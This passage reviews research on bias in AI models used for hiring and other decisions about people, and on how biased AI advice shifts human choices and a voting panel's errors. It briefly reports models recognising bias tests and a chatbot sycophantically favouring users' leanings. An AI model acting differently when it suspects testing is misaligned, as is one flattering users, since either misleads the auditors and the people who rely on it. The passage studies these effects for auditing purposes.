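In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, Rozado (2026) tested 20 models on 24 kinds of decision. Half the decisions gave the chosen person something, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and half took something away, such as a job or a home. Each model saw two different documents, one labelled with a man's name and gender and the other with a woman's, and picked one person. Rozado then swapped the labels and asked again, so that the stronger document helped each gender equally.

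Across 23,983 favourable decisions, the models chose the woman 56.4% of the time, a signed preference score of 12.8% for women. Removing the gender field but leaving the names reduced this share to 54.1%. In unfavourable decisions, the models chose the woman 48.7% of the time, close to even. A company that tests its model only on promotions therefore doesn't know how it would behave in redundancy decisions.

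The candidate listed first won 57.2% of the favourable decisions, so position mattered slightly more than gender. This estimate is less reliable than the one for gender because Rozado swapped the labels but left the documents in place, so a better document that happened to come first adds to the apparent order effect. These chance differences in quality should mostly cancel out over hundreds of pairs, but reversing the order of the documents would have removed their effect. The significance tests also treat every decision as independent, although all 20 models judged documents from the same set of 1,200, so the results are probably less certain than the tiny p-values imply.

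Other researchers have found the opposite order effect, which favors the second option. The four models Roy and colleagues tested chose the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second, by 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the stronger CV came first, these two models picked it less than half the time. An auditor therefore can't correct for order by assuming that first place always helps.

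The size of the effect can also vary with the type of case. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged men and women in several professions. Their answers changed with the order of presentation, much more for some professions than for others. An earlier experiment with people had found no such effect, so a committee may not think to look for one.

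Long lists need a separate test. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models favoured early positions more strongly as the number of options grew, in tests with up to 160 options. Its tasks were not about hiring, but the same bias could affect a panel that pastes 120 applications into one request. The auditor can't try every order of 120 applications, but can shuffle the file fifty times and check whether an applicant's rank depends on the application's position.

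### Choices between candidates or separate scores

An auditor can ask the model to choose between two versions of a CV or to score each one separately. A forced choice may reveal a bias that separate scores don't show, because a model that would give both CVs 7 out of 10 has to choose one.

Scoring candidates separately can still reveal a bias. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, five models scored candidates with women's names an average of 0.16 points higher than equally qualified candidates with men's names, across 2,976 pairs. The difference was clear for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not statistically significant for Llama 3.3 70B.

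A benchmark on charitable aid reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using five models including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They found no reversal, and none of the 36 planned comparisons of race and gender remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 of a place in a list of four. In lending and triage, their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as the biggest one in the aid benchmark.

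Asking for scores keeps the order of candidates out of the request, but a 70 from one model may not mean the same as a 70 from another. Roy and colleagues found that the score that best separated a model's own "shortlist" answers from its "reject" answers was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A panel with a pass mark of 60 could therefore get a much longer shortlist after changing models, even with the same applicants.

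Yes-or-no answers are simpler but leave most pairs tied. Gao and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, whether to call each candidate for a phone screening. In 953 of 24,024 pairs it said yes only to the candidate with a typically white name, and in 443 only to the one with a typically Black name. The signed preference score is

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1%

which looks negligible. Where the name did change the answer, however, it helped the white candidate more than twice as often. A shortlist is full of borderline cases, so a small overall score can understate what happens near the cut-off.

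The main test should use whatever format the committee uses. Scores out of 100 are worth adding as a second test because they were the most sensitive to real changes in qualifications in Roy and colleagues' experiment.

### Models that prefer their own writing

The panel's last question was whether the model prefers applications that a model wrote or polished. This is harder to test than the effect of names, because the versions written with and without AI may differ in quality. If the AI version is clearer, preferring it may be reasonable.

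Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, started with 2,245 CVs that people had written before language models were in wide use. They removed the opening summary from each and had nine models write a replacement from the rest of the CV. Each model then saw only its own summary and the human one, in random order, and chose between them. Their measure is the share of choices for the model's own text minus the share for the other, which equals a signed preference score when there are no ties.

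Eight of the nine models preferred their own summaries, with scores from 26% to 98%. After Xu and colleagues adjusted for features of the text such as length, tone and similarity to the rest of the CV, the five larger models still scored between 67% and 82%. GPT-4o scored highest, at 82%, which means it chose its own text about 91% of the time and the human text about 9%.

Measured features can't capture everything that makes a summary good. Some of the human summaries were only a few words long, while the models were instructed to write a normal length. The researchers therefore also had 18 people judge 30 pairs each without knowing who wrote which summary. The three models in this comparison still tended to choose their own summaries where people preferred the human one. This is better evidence of bias than the regression, although it comes from a small sample. In another check, the models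 only polished the human summary, and most still preferred their own version, though generally less strongly.

Much of what is called "self-preference" may be a preference for AI prose over human prose. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own, and when the researchers used human judgements to control for quality, no model showed a significant preference for its own text over another model's. An engineer who wrote her own CV is at much the same disadvantage either way.

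Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting. Five candidates each entered a pool twice, once with a human-written summary and once with the model's, and the model picked four of the ten CVs. Without bias, each kind would take two places on average. The paper reports that candidates who used the model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. This would ordinarily mean a relative increase, but elsewhere the paper uses "more likely" for a gap in percentage points. The AI versions took between 2.2 and 2.5 of the four places if the figures are relative increases, and between 2.6 and 3.5 if they are percentage-point gaps. Anyone relying on a similar figure in a vendor's audit would need to know which measure it uses.

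### Averages, extremes and the wording of summaries

The average effect of a name on a model's scores can be zero even when names change many individual scores. For example, if a woman's name adds 10 points to half the CVs and takes 10 points off the other half, the changes cancel out in the average, even though every applicant's score depends on her name.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, looked for this pattern in summaries of CVs. They built 1,073 artificial CVs and made eight versions of each, with names signalling different combinations of race and gender. Four fairly small models wrote nearly a million summaries, comparing each applicant with a real job advert. Three sentences of each summary described the applicant's experience and a fourth evaluated how well it suited the job.

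Models vary their wording even when the request stays the same, so the researchers ran every request twice with the same name. They set the threshold at the cutoff for the largest 5% of these same-name differences and counted how often changing the name produced a difference above it. The average length and tone of the summaries hardly changed with the name, and the factual sentences stayed largely accurate. However, the three open models (Llama, Gemma and Qwen) produced unusually large differences in the evaluative sentence more often when the name changed than when it stayed the same. GPT-4o-mini stayed close to its normal variation.

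Llama described the same applicant for a chief executive's post under different names. Under an Asian woman's name, it credited the applicant with "the ability to direct staff". Under a Black man's name, it listed "staff management" and similar duties as strengths. A classifier scored the first sentence 0.08 and the second 0.90 for agency, meaning language that presents someone as taking charge. Many readers would see a smaller difference, so these measurements need to be checked against decisions.

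Nghiem and colleagues therefore had two models score the applicants for fit, working from the full CV, from the evaluative sentence alone or from the whole summary. If *k* of an applicant's eight versions reach the pass mark, the share of name pairs that get different decisions is

*k*(8 − *k*) / 28

For example, when seven versions pass and one fails, a quarter of the pairs differ. With a pass mark of 6 out of 10 and summaries written by Gemma, the averages were:

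| What the scoring model read | GPT-4o-mini scoring | Gemma scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Full CV | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Evaluative sentence alone | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the models read full CVs, they consistently scored some groups higher than others. When GPT-4o-mini read only the summary's evaluative sentence, no group had a detectable advantage, but more individual decisions depended on the name. An audit of group averages would therefore have passed the version with the less stable decisions. Decisions were much more stable when the model read the whole summary, which suggests that the factual sentences steadied the scores.

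Between 72% and 88% of the cases that changed unusually much when researchers changed the applicant's name also changed unusually much when they reran the case with the same name. So the name changes mostly affected results that were already unstable. A panel can find many of these cases simply by running the same request twice and comparing the answers.

Auditing only the final ranking would miss a change in how a summary describes someone, but a change in wording may not affect any decision, so auditing the wording alone isn't enough either. The judges used for the table were also models, so the results don't show how human readers would react.

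### Estimating the weight of each attribute

Matched pairs usually test one feature at a time, so they can't show how the model weighs features against each other. Attribute-weight estimation varies many features at once and uses regression to estimate how many points each adds or removes. It suits the third reference standard, the group's own stated priorities, because the panel can compare the model's weights with those the panel meant to apply.

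Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, did this for Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers. They generated every combination of a set of skills, experience levels, daily rates, names and other attributes, which gave 10,800 profiles of software developers. They paired each profile with 16 project descriptions and had Gemini 2.0 Flash score all 172,800 combinations out of 10. The model they fitted was

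score = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε

where α is the score of a reference candidate who fits the project well, each x is 1 if the profile departs from that candidate in a particular way and 0 if it doesn't, each β is the number of points the departure adds or removes, and ε is what the attributes leave unexplained. Because the design includes every combination, the attributes aren't correlated with one another, and each β shows the effect of one attribute alone.

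Too little experience lowered a candidate's score by 2.25 points, no track record on the platform by 1.2, and the wrong skills by 0.7. On average, a woman's name raised the score by 0.002 points and an Arabic man's name by 0.001, neither distinguishable from zero.

The weights also showed that the model took points off freelancers who charged less than the client's budget, as well as those who charged more. A test of names would have missed this. In its explanations, the model described a low rate as a possible sign of inexperience. A client who wanted to save money would have received advice that worked against that aim, and could not have told this from the ranking.

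Average weights can hide differences in how the model treats particular groups. An Arabic man's name lowered a candidate's score by 0.026 points when everything else matched the project, but lack of experience then lowered his score by 0.071 points less than it lowered a European man's. The results also depend on the job and the format. Women's names lowered the average score for writers of web content. Names and education counted for more when the model ranked three developers together instead of scoring them separately. The method can measure the effects of only the attributes that the auditor included, and some of its artificial combinations would rarely occur in real applications.

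### Why a clean result may not hold

Many tests use prompts with much less detail than a recruiter would give. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that four models showed little gender bias with a simple prompt but substantially favoured women once the prompt included realistic details about the employer. Removing every phrase about diversity from the company description did not eliminate the bias.

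The job advert can also affect a model's scores. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models scored women 0.82 points lower out of 10 when the advert used "agentic" language, which stresses assertiveness and drive, than when it used the alternative wording. Men's scores did not differ significantly. The main comparison changed the job title as well as the description, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. The panel still has reason to test with the advert it will publish.

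A result may also stop holding when the vendor updates the model. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo, from May 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini, from July 2024, favoured Black names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no detectable gap. A panel that added points to Black applicants to correct for the first model's bias would have increased the second model's bias. The study is good evidence that a test of one version doesn't cover the next, but it is weak evidence of a trend across the industry because it compares 13 later models with only one from 2023.

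A model may also recognise that it is being tested for bias. Vohra and Ravikiran gave five models sets of four applications that were identical except for names suggesting different races, and the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But they also tied every set in which the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so recognising the test may not explain the equal rankings. The prompt allowed ties, and a tie is appropriate for applications that are otherwise identical. The result therefore doesn't show how the models would treat applicants whose CVs differ.

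To disguise the test, the researchers put the names on applications of different quality, with each race appearing equally often at each level of quality and in each position. When the models answered in their own words, they called the request a fairness test only 2% of the time. Given a list of possible purposes, they chose the fairness test for 70% of these sets of applications, but also for 74% of sets with no racial contrast, so the list itself evidently suggested the answer. A panel can use the same disguise by swapping names between different real CVs, as Rozado did with documents. Differences in quality add noise, though, so the test needs more pairs.

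The disguise can cause errors because the groups no longer have identical CVs within each request. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side tests, the schedule put Black names on weaker applications. Under the original instructions, these averaged 2.96 on a scale of 1 to 5, against 3.39 for the applications with white names. After Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions, Black names therefore appeared to score about 0.4 points lower than white names, but on the same applications the rewording made almost no difference to the gap. Before interpreting any gap, an auditor should count how often each group's names appeared on each CV.

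## Measuring how far biased advice moves one person

A matched-pair test might show the hiring panel that its adviser model ranks applicants with men's names higher, but it can't show whether the panel's members will then prefer men too. They may ignore the ranking. The model may also give different advice in conversation than it does in a test.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found a case of the second kind. They asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some people first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the charity all £97 in all 20 queries. But the donations it suggested to people it was advising averaged about £37, almost the same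 as those suggested by human advisers.

Donations averaged £25.80 after a chat with the model, £28.30 after a chat with a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The sample was too small to rule out an effect. Compared with no advice, the model's advice could have changed the average donation by anything from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1. Still, nothing suggests that the model pulled people towards giving everything away, even though an auditor would have expected this from the model's own answers. An auditor therefore has to measure both the advice that people actually receive and how far it moves them.

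### Randomising the advice

The auditor gives everyone the same cases and decides at random which advice each person gets. Some people get no advice. Others get neutral advice, which recommends candidates from group A and group B equally often. The rest get biased advice, which favors group A for half of them and group B for the other half.

The group without advice shows which way people lean on their own, but it is a poor baseline for measuring bias. Advice also brings facts and arguments, which can move people against the bias. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people say which way they were leaning and then make decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing or sharing money. Their chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a user's leaning than against it. Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than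 those who had no chat. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected the chatbot to drive such people further apart.

When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot agree with users even more, choices converged less, which shows that the bias had an effect. The information in the advice seems to have outweighed the bias, so a comparison with no advice would have hidden the bias's influence. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some agreement from a chatbot and allow for it, so only an unusual amount of agreement sways them.

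Reversing the bias shows whether its influence depends on what people already wanted. If panel members already lean towards A, a test that uses only advice biased towards A would overstate the advice's influence because of selective adherence. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal* describes an experiment with several simulated biases, in which all four groups of participants started with similar gender stereotypes and then changed their choices according to the bias they saw.

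### The transfer ratio

The transfer ratio is the shift in people's choices under biased advice divided by the shift in the advice itself, both measured from neutral advice. In an invented test, people choose group A 50% of the time when the advice is neutral. When the adviser recommends A 80% of the time, they choose A 71% of the time. The ratio is

T = (71 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 21/30 = 0.7

A ratio of 0 means the bias has no effect on people's choices, and a ratio of 1 means all of it passes into them. A ratio above 1 means people amplify the bias, and a negative ratio means they move away from it.

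Small experiments give imprecise ratios. With 200 people per group making one choice each, the 95% interval for T would run from about 0.4 to 1.0. The reversed condition gives a second ratio. Suppose that when the adviser recommends A only 20% of the time, people still choose A 44% of the time. They have moved 6 points out of a possible 30, a ratio of 0.2. The gap between 0.7 and 0.2 suggests selective adherence, which averaging the two ratios would hide.

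Psychologists have long used a similar measure, the weight of advice, for numerical estimates. A person makes a first estimate A, hears a recommendation R and gives a second estimate B, and the weight is

(B − A) / (R − A)

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets. People moved 32% of the way to the advice when its source sounded poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when the source sounded good. This percentage, the weight of advice, measures movement towards any advice, good or bad, whereas the transfer ratio measures only the part due to bias.

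Both measures are averages, and *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* notes that an average weight can hide a mixture of strategies. A transfer ratio of 0.7 could mean that everyone follows the advice in 70% of cases, or that seven people in ten always follow it and the other three never do. An employer could retrain or replace those seven only if the auditor reports results for each person.

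The auditor should also record which choices people make, because accuracy can stay the same while the errors change direction. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found that 290 people performed equally well with recommendations and with a design built around hypotheses, but with recommendations they decided on less evidence and their errors changed direction.

The panel can estimate how far the model's advice would shift its members' choices by multiplying the bias in its matched-pair result by the transfer ratio. A signed preference score of 15% for men's names means that the model picks the man 57.5% of the time, or 7.5 points above neutral, if ties split evenly. With a transfer ratio of 0.7, panel members would pick the man about 5 points more often than they otherwise would. Detecting a shift that small directly would take nearly 1,600 choices in each group, which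 is one reason experimenters usually test much larger biases. The estimate assumes that the ratio is the same for small biases as for large ones, which may not be true.

### Biased recommendations about job applicants

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the panel's situation. The researchers recruited Americans online to choose interviewees for 16 occupations, half of them well paid, such as sales engineer, and half badly paid, such as housekeeper. Each scenario had five CVs. Two belonged to white men and two to equally qualified men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth applicant was unqualified, which helped to disguise the purpose of the test. Participants had four minutes to choose three people. The researchers discarded scenarios in which someone chose the unqualified applicant or a fault had affected the recommendations,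 which left 1,526 scenarios from 528 people.

Wilson and colleagues tested six advice conditions: no recommendations, neutral recommendations, and moderate or severe bias in either direction. Severe bias meant recommending both candidates from one side and neither from the other. Moderate bias used the rates at which three language models had favoured white candidates in a simulated screening, with those rates reversed for bias in the other direction.

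The researchers simulated the AI recommendations instead of using a real model so that they could set the bias exactly, according to the University of Washington's account of the work. This makes the denominator of the transfer ratio unusually reliable, but participants saw only which candidates the "AI" recommended, without the paragraphs of praise that a real model would write.

With no advice, people favoured white candidates in 49% of scenarios for well-paid jobs and 41% for badly paid ones. Neither figure differed significantly from the result under neutral advice. "Favouring" here means interviewing two white candidates and one other, instead of the reverse. The published rates give these transfer ratios:

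| Jobs | Advice favouring white candidates | People favouring white candidates | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well paid | 50% (neutral) | 48.8% | |
| | 73.7% | 75.0% | 1.1 |
| | 26.3% | 25.0% | 1.0 |
| | 100% | 90.4% | 0.8 |
| | 0% | 9.3% | 0.8 |
| Badly paid | 50% (neutral) | 53.7% | |
| | 76.5% | 70.4% | 0.6 |
| | 23.5% | 22.7% | 1.2 |
| | 100% | 84.8% | 0.6 |
| | 0% | 13.8% | 0.8 |

People's choices reflected much of the bias in the advice in every condition, whichever group it favoured. The ratios above 1 don't show that people amplified the bias, because under moderate bias people's rates never differed significantly from the rates in the advice. Two of the four moderate conditions didn't differ significantly from neutral either, so the ratios for moderate bias are rough. Under severe bias, people's choices were slightly but significantly less biased than the advice.

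The figure of 90% is easy to misread. People had to interview three of the four qualified candidates, so they always included at least one from each side. If they favoured white candidates in a share *p* of scenarios, those candidates got

(1 + *p*) / 3

of the interviews. Severe bias therefore raised white candidates' share of interviews for well-paid jobs from about 50% to 63%, when the most that the format allowed was 67%.

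Wilson and colleagues asked participants afterwards what they thought of the recommendations. People who thought them good or important tended to make more biased choices, but people with a low opinion of them were often swayed too. For well-paid jobs, people who rated the recommendations as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates when the advice severely favoured other candidates than when they had no advice. People who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. People may find it harder to notice a bias they don't expect. Because these comparisons are between people who formed different opinions, we can't tell whether the opinions caused the choices.

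Participants also took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly someone pairs racial groups with words or pictures of high and low status. Some took it before choosing candidates and others afterwards. Those who took it first made choices that were about 13% less stereotyped. For example, they favoured Black and Hispanic candidates more often for well-paid jobs. The University of Washington presents this as a drop in bias and suggests that employers might include such tests in training.

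The evidence for that is weak. The order of the tasks had a significant effect that depended on the type of job, but no direct comparison between the two orders was significant. The effect also concerns how people treated well-paid and badly paid jobs in general, so it doesn't show that the test made anyone less likely to follow biased advice. People's test scores did not predict their choices either.

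### Conversations with a partisan model

Unlike a recommendation label, a chatbot can answer questions. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 American Democrats and Republicans talk freely with GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made the model liberal, conservative or neutral, and participants didn't know which version they had. In one task, they acted as a mayor dividing leftover funds between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a split, discussed it with the model and then proposed a final one.

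Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share of an imaginary city's budget by 5.7 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.4 to 9.0) and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. Twelve of the 16 comparisons with the neutral model were statistically significant. Party loyalty evidently did not stop people from being influenced by a model with the opposite leaning, at least in this budgeting task. Fisher and colleagues checked the models' bias with a political questionnaire, but calculating a transfer ratio would require the budgets that the models recommended, in the same percentage points as people's own.

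The other task asked for opinions on obscure subjects. On topics that liberals usually support, the liberal model seemed to have no effect compared with the neutral model. The neutral model had already moved supporters of both parties in the liberal direction, leaving little room for a further shift. An auditor should therefore test "neutral" advice against no advice before using it as a baseline.

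Just over half of the people who had a biased model recognised that it was biased, but they were not swayed significantly less than those who did not. Awareness might still help somewhat, because the groups were small and people were only asked about bias after the conversation. People who said they knew more about AI than most were less affected in one analysis, with weaker evidence of the same effect in two others. The bias was also hard to detect from the models' style, because all three versions used much the same persuasive techniques. They differed in the considerations they raised, such as "the safety of our citizens" from the conservative one.

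### Moral advice from a machine or from people

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, compared a machine's influence with that of a unanimous group. They gave 165 people 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. One group answered on a video call after hearing the researchers' accomplices, who posed as participants and had agreed on their answers beforehand. Two groups heard a synthetic voice that they took for an AI. One of these heard only the voice's answer, and the other also heard a sentence or two of moral reasoning. A fourth group answered without any influence. In 12 of the dilemmas, the accomplices or the voice gave an answer that most people would reject.

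On the researchers' index, where a lower score means more conformity, the group facing people scored 1.12, the group that heard the AI's reasons scored 1.23, and the group that heard only its answers scored 1.56. The first two scores were not significantly different, so an AI that gave two sentences of justification apparently had about as much influence as a group of people. This comparison holds only if the researchers interpreted their index correctly. The paper describes the index as the distance from answers derived from the uninfluenced group, yet treats a small distance as conformity to advice that contradicted that group.

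Participants gave each answer aloud and also wrote one on a private form. When they faced people, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% when they faced an AI that gave reasons and 0.8% when it gave none. Venerina and colleagues conclude that people pretended to agree with a human majority, while the AI's reasoning changed their minds. The first claim is convincing, but the second is less so, because people who heard the AI without reasons mostly kept their own opinions, and their spoken and written answers matched even more closely. Experiments on advice should collect private answers, because people may agree aloud only out of politeness.

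### Bias that persists after the advice ends

A panel member who has used a biased model for one appointment may judge the next applicants without it. To find out whether the bias remains, the auditor can withdraw the advice and keep recording people's choices. Vicente and Matute (2023) did this in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. Their participants had the easy task of deciding whether an image of a tissue sample showed a disease by judging which of two colours of cell was more common. A fictitious AI gave correct advice except on samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells, where it was always wrong.

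In the second experiment, which had 199 participants, people who received the AI's advice misclassified 35% of these samples, compared with 6% for people working alone. After the advice stopped, the rates were 18% and 5%, so nearly half of the gap remained. People who had used the AI were also more likely to extend its mistake to evenly mixed samples, which had no right answer and which it had never advised them on.

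A third experiment found that practicing first without the AI did not protect people. Their error rate on the critical samples rose from 7% to 37% once the advice began. About 81% of the participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's recommendations.

A follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), compared people who had used the AI with people who never had. Those who used it misclassified 35% of the critical samples with the advice and 24% after it ended, compared with 4% and then 6% for those who never used it. Among people warned beforehand that AI can be biased, the rate was 32% during the advice and 15% afterwards. That 15% was not significantly different from either the 6% for people who never used the AI or the 24% for people who used it without a warning.

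The whole task took about 13 minutes, so "afterwards" here means within minutes. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* also reports that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI become more biased in several kinds of task. Neither result shows whether a recruiter would carry a model's bias into next year's hiring decisions.

The lingering effect of biased advice also complicates experiments that show one person several kinds of advice. Wilson and colleagues presented neutral and biased recommendations in random order, so some people saw neutral advice just after biased advice. If the biased advice was still influencing them, it would have shifted the baseline and made the measured effect too small.

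### Laboratory samples, obvious bias and short tasks

Most of these participants were online volunteers or students with no stake in the outcome. A panel member who will work with the new engineer for years has more reason to read the applications. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters searching by hand on a real recruitment platform produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and fairer still when they deliberated more. This suggests that the behavior of hurried volunteers doesn't reliably predict that of careful professionals, though the comparison doesn't measure how biased advice changes a recruiter's mind. Expertise alone may not help, since Benk and Miller found experts as susceptible as novices to the shift in errors.

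How far biased advice moves someone depends as much on the case as on the person. Wilson and colleagues made their four main candidates equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the advice. In Vicente and Matute's task, the evidence on the screen contradicted the bad advice, and people followed it far less. When the advice was wrong every time, their error rate rose by 29 percentage points, a ratio of about 0.3 with no advice as the baseline. The tasks differ in other ways too, but a model will probably have the most influence on a panel's close decisions.

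When a bias is obvious, people can absorb a smaller fraction of it but still shift more overall. For well-paid jobs, severe bias moved Wilson and colleagues' participants by about 40 points and moderate bias by about 25, although participants absorbed a smaller fraction of the severe bias. An experimenter who exaggerates a bias to get a clear result may therefore underestimate the fraction of a subtle bias that people would absorb. It would also be a mistake to expect a 40-point shift from the panel's own model, which leans by only 7.5 points.

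Short tasks can overstate or understate how much people rely on biased advice. Having four minutes to review five CVs encourages people to rely on whatever advice they have, and a panel with an afternoon might rely on it less. But trust also takes time to build, and an experiment with only four scenarios could miss its growth. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, people repeated more of the AI's mistakes later in the assisted phase than earlier. Longer use might instead teach people where the model goes wrong, if they were told about its mistakes.

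The panel can get a better estimate of its own ratio by reusing past applications. Colleagues who know the work but not the applicants would judge these applications in the usual amount of time, using paragraphs the model actually wrote. The auditor would give some colleagues the original ranking and others a version that reverses the model's preference between the matched names.

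## Calculating what a shared adviser does to a group's errors

The transfer ratio describes one person at a time, but a panel's decision also depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. They are more likely to do so when all five consult the same adviser model.

### Why groups often beat their members

If one member overrates an engineer and another underrates her, the average of their ratings is closer to the truth than at least one of the two. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls this error cancellation and notes that it requires independent opinions. The gain is moderate. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* collected more than 500,000 answers to 1,000 questions and found that the crowd's answer was on average more accurate than about 65% of individual answers.

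Majority votes benefit in the same way, on two conditions that *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) sets out: members must do better than chance, and their errors must not be highly correlated. Suppose the panel has to settle whether an applicant meets a certification rule, which is a question with a right answer. Each of the five members is right with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that at least three are right is

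M(*q*) = 10*q*³(1 − *q*)² + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + *q*⁵

where the three terms cover exactly three, four and five correct members. If each is right 70% of the time, then

M(0.7) = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 83.7%

so the panel is considerably more reliable than anyone on it.

### Adding an adviser

All five members now consult the same AI adviser, which is right 80% of the time. Each member follows it with probability 0.6 and otherwise relies on their own judgement. Voting theorists call such an adviser an opinion leader. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) traces the opinion-leader model to work by Boland, Proschan and Tong.

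When the adviser is right, a member is right with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. When it is wrong, only members who ignore it can be right, so the probability is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Overall, each member is right

0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.28 = 76%

of the time, up from 70%. The majority is right

0.8 × M(0.88) + 0.2 × M(0.28) = 0.8 × 0.986 + 0.2 × 0.138 = 81.6%

of the time, down from 83.7%. Every member has improved and the panel has got worse. The damage comes from shared error, a mistake that several people make together because they relied on the same source. On the one question in five where the adviser is wrong, the majority is right only 13.8% of the time.

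| Chance of following the adviser | Each member right | Majority right | Majority right when the adviser is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| 0.2 | 72% | 84.8% | 61.1% |
| 0.3 | 73% | 84.4% | 48.1% |
| 0.4 | 74% | 83.6% | 35.3% |
| 0.6 | 76% | 81.6% | 13.8% |
| 1 | 80% | 80.0% | 0% |

A little reliance helps because the adviser adds a good opinion without overriding the other five. The benefit disappears once members follow the adviser about 38% of the time. If they always follow it, the panel's decision is simply the adviser's.

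Another way to see the loss is to count how many independent votes the panel still has. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula from survey statistics,

n_eff = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

where *k* is the number of voters and *ρ* the average correlation between their errors. Karge shows that when the adviser is exactly as accurate as the members, *ρ* is the square of the chance of following it, which would be 0.36 here. The better adviser in the example gives 0.32, so the five members are worth about 2.2 independent ones. If they follow it 30% of the time, they are worth 3.9.

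A very large group of such members would almost always be right without an adviser, but a shared adviser can limit the group's accuracy however many people join. This happens when the adviser's influence on members exceeds a threshold, which Karge gives in general form and which is about 0.29 for members who are right 70% of the time. Above it, a large group fails whenever the adviser does, so its accuracy can't exceed the adviser's 80%. *Managing AI Advice in Crowd Decision-Making* reached a compatible result with a different model, finding that the harm from wrong advice, relative to the benefit of right advice, grows with the size of the crowd.

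### When the errors fall on one kind of applicant

So far the adviser has made mistakes at random. Suppose instead that it is right about 90% of applicants with domestic degrees and 70% of those with foreign degrees. With equal numbers of each, it is still right 80% of the time, and the panel's overall accuracy is still 81.6%.

| | Domestic degree | Foreign degree | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser right | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
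| Each member right | 82% | 70% | 12 points |
| Majority right | 90.1% | 73.1% | 17 points |

Relative to a baseline adviser that is right 80% of the time for both groups, the transfer ratio is 0.6 for a member and 0.85 for the panel. Voting amplifies the bias here because it turns a modest tilt in each member's judgement into a larger tilt in the panel's decisions. If the members averaged scores instead, the panel's ratio would stay at 0.6. An auditor who measures the ratio on individuals and assumes it also holds for a voting panel may therefore underestimate the effect.

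### Assumptions that could reverse the result

The fall from 83.7% to 81.6% is small, and fairly ordinary changes, such as a more accurate adviser, reverse it. If members still follow the adviser 60% of the time, the panel breaks even when the adviser is right 82.5% of the time. When the adviser is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 90.1% of the time. The loss in the example depends on the adviser being more accurate than each member but less accurate than the panel voting without it.

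The calculation also assumes that people follow wrong advice as readily as right advice. If they followed right advice 60% of the time and wrong advice only 30%, the majority would be right 88.5% of the time.

Finally, the example assumes that the members' own errors are independent, which is seldom true of real colleagues. In *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), medical trainees at a Chinese hospital diagnosed 30 lung scans. Some trainees had help from a predictive, not generative, AI that was right on 25 of the scans. Its help raised the average trainee's accuracy from 67.8% to 75.5%, close to the rise in the example. But when the researchers combined the trainees' answers into simulated committees of three, accuracy rose from 70.5% to 82.6%, whereas the example would lead us to expect a fall.

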